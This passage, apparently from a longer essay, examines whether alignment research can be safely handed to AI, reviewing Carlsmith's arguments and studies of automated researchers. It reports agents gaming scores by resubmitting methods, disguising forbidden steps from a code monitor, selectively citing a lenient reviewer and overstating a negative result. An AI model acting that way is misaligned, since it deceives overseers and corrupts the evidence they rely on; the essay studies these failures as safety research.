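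Karnofsky's reply is convincing against Wentworth's description of the people who favour outsourcing, since a company can put its best alignment researchers in charge of the AI. Byrnes's comparison is less secure, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Someone reading a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research, not just to please her. She may have much weaker evidence that an AI was trying to do so, and would then have to check its paper more closely to be equally confident. People who do the research themselves also learn things that a client who only reads the results will miss.

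Kosoy, whose later review defended checking against Wentworth's criticism, also raised two problems. A company could train an AI to explain its research in whatever way helps the reader most. The company can test those explanations on subjects its staff understand, but it can't easily tell whether the training carries over to alignment, where they don't know the answers. The other problem is the company's own judgement, because a reckless company could ask its AI for advice and then carry out the reckless plan it gets back. She thought a company could benefit from outsourcing if it moved one step at a time and considered each proposal at length.

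Another commenter, James Payor, complained that people with no solid plan for human researchers to solve alignment were already using the prospect of automated research to justify building dangerous technology faster. Unlike Kosoy's cautious client, a company that did this would have committed itself to the AI's help before finding out whether it could judge that help.

### Which alignment research people can evaluate

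Carlsmith thinks that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and that a great deal depends on how they can evaluate the research. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Other research resembles ordinary biology or physics, and people evaluate it by asking whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. The rest is conceptual research, such as a plan for controlling a system that nobody can yet build. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, much as they do in philosophy.

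People have a good record of judging experiments but a poor record of settling philosophical disputes. Carlsmith therefore expects experimental alignment research to be safer to automate than conceptual research, which worries him most. Even experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a company that asks an AI to match the best human work has to decide whose opinion of "best" to use.

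Carlsmith recommends aiming first for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The company would then only have to judge research as good as people can already produce. The commenter aysja doubted that there is much room, if any, between an AI clever enough to solve new scientific problems and one clever enough to deceive its principals. Carlsmith treats deception as a separate problem. A company might prevent it, detect it, or get good research out of a deceptive AI anyway, though he finds the last option "quite scary".

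Someone who can't judge a piece of research can look at how it was produced. A reader who doesn't understand string theory might still trust a textbook on it because she knows something about the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith suggests studying an AI's internal workings and its behaviour on tasks that people can check, to predict how it will behave on tasks that they can't. Dalcy, a commenter on Wentworth's post, proposed one such test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a major discovery, such as Claude Shannon's information theory, and see whether it arrives at something equivalent. The judges would know what to look for. Dalcy conceded that there may be too few suitable discoveries, and that success at rediscovering old ideas might not carry over to new ones.

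People can also use AI to help them judge, for example by splitting a hard question into small ones. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, since a large team of casual online workers probably couldn't judge a new string theory paper, however small the questions were. But he points out that companies would also need better ways to judge research for other valuable work, such as curing cancer, so alignment researchers won't have to develop them alone.

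Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve these ways of judging the rest. This is a serious answer to Wentworth, because the client would become less ignorant with the expert's help. For instance, automated researchers might run thousands of experiments on when a debate between models helps a weak judge. But somebody would still have to decide whether a method that worked on questions with known answers will work on questions without them. That decision is partly conceptual, so the company would face a smaller version of the original problem.

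### Ten failures with a score attached

A company that can measure success can already hand some of this work to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers on this problem, which suited them because they could run an experiment, see the score and try again.

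Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied this approach to ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour, and get a score from a separate program. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before each run to stop them from using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.

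The score combined three to five public tests of the failure. If the untrained model scored *s*₀ on a test with a maximum of 1, and the trained model scored *s*, the agent had closed a share

(*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀)

of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent, but it scored zero here. The agents therefore had to improve on every test. This mattered, because when Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

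With several tests, it usually did. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had not known about. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, the selected methods did better than no treatment in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method, at $150 an hour. The agents cost about $4 an hour each. On the seven failures for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could try about 150 methods and report the best. If 150 methods were equally good, and random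 error in the scores had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

Some agents tried to exploit this kind of luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the researchers relied on another AI to find the cheating, so the true number may be higher.

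In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65 per cent in simulated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. As measured by these audits, a weaker model had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet had been trying to improve its results on these same audits, so the comparison is weak evidence about failures they don't cover.

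The agents owed much of their success to people who had already decided what counts as deception or sycophancy and written tests for it. Similarly, when Sumner translated Bun, tests recorded most of the requirements before the AI began. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have automated the rest of alignment research. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". They say new or rare failures are a problem for their approach, because the agents have no goal to work toward when nobody has written a test.

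### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a score by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives, which is not alignment research but calls for similar skills. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and money for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would for a leading conference.

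They rejected both, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors'. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started over.

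A repeat of one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults, which makes it less likely that the result was due to one model or the software around it. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers published the reviews and logs so others could check their interpretation, and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

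The researchers who graded these papers had spent months on the same questions, which makes them the kind of client Wentworth recommends. They recognised the failures and could explain them in detail, so they would have known what to correct in another round. That gives the optimist some hope about expert clients. But like Wentworth's uncle, they could recognise a bad product and still did not get a good one. We can't tell from the experiment how well they would have done by working with the agent, because they gave it no advice on the research between setting the question and grading the result. An expert who checked the work after five hours might have told the agent to go back to exploring.

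*Aligning Autoresearch (2026)*, a paper from October, reports that the best results still come from agents that interact with human researchers. When people and agents created new tests for AI systems, the people were pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues seem to have found otherwise. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and 30 from the agents' own ideas, and the two groups did about equally well. The most likely explanation is that Chen's agents already had tests to aim at, whereas the people and agents in the October study had to decide what to test. If so, an expert client contributes most before there is anything to score.

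### When the client has neither a score nor expertise

Neither experiment included a client who knew little about the subject, but we can infer from Kirgis and colleagues' logs how such a client might have been misled. The agents consulted several AI reviewers, and the most lenient recommended accepting early drafts. The others were much more critical, yet both agents cited the favourable opinion in their final reports. A manager who read only the report would have seen a list of completed experiments, careful caveats and a recommendation to publish. Even the experts found the papers hard to follow. The agents' review process never ended in a recommendation to accept, which might have warned her. But since both papers were bad, we don't know whether those reviewers can recognise good research or would reject everything.

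One agent in the study tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it argued that no method of that kind could work. The grader called this "a huge leap". An unjustified negative result wastes time in most fields, but in alignment it can be falsely reassuring. An agent might try six ways of provoking a model into deception, fail each time, and report that the model does not deceive, which a company in a hurry would welcome.

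*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of error is a danger even if the AI is not sabotaging the research. Researchers who find no way to align the next model at least know that they have failed, but if their research contains a serious mistake that neither people nor AI systems notice, they go ahead with false confidence. More research may not protect them if it all relies on the same mistaken assumption, just as five reviewers with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

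Expert companies can also miss problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)*, a September paper about outside evaluators working within AI companies, describes a version of a model that Anthropic saved during training. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, yet it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic needed this more specific test to see the failure, and the test was based on an attack that had already happened. Companies also can't yet rely on research agents to find such problems, because the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were not good enough at locating reward hacks.

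*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also repeats a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that models may get better at building more capable systems faster than they get better at alignment research, because AI companies train them heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check. The client would then have to judge work on ever more powerful models with help that was not improving as quickly.

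A client who can't judge whether a model is safe may do better to ask the AI for evidence that it is dangerous. In 2023, DirectedEvolution asked ChatGPT to propose solutions to a published alignment problem and then find ways to defeat them. The answers were not new, and Wentworth also objected to the broader idea of outsourcing the checks. He compared it to the client in the sketch hiring someone to work out how to check the lines, when she should be drawing some herself. But someone who can't judge a plan can sometimes follow one clear example of its failure, just as the clinic's receptionists didn't need to understand the software to see that the morning slots had gone. If the AI finds no such example, the client learns much less, because the plan may be sound or the search may have been poor.
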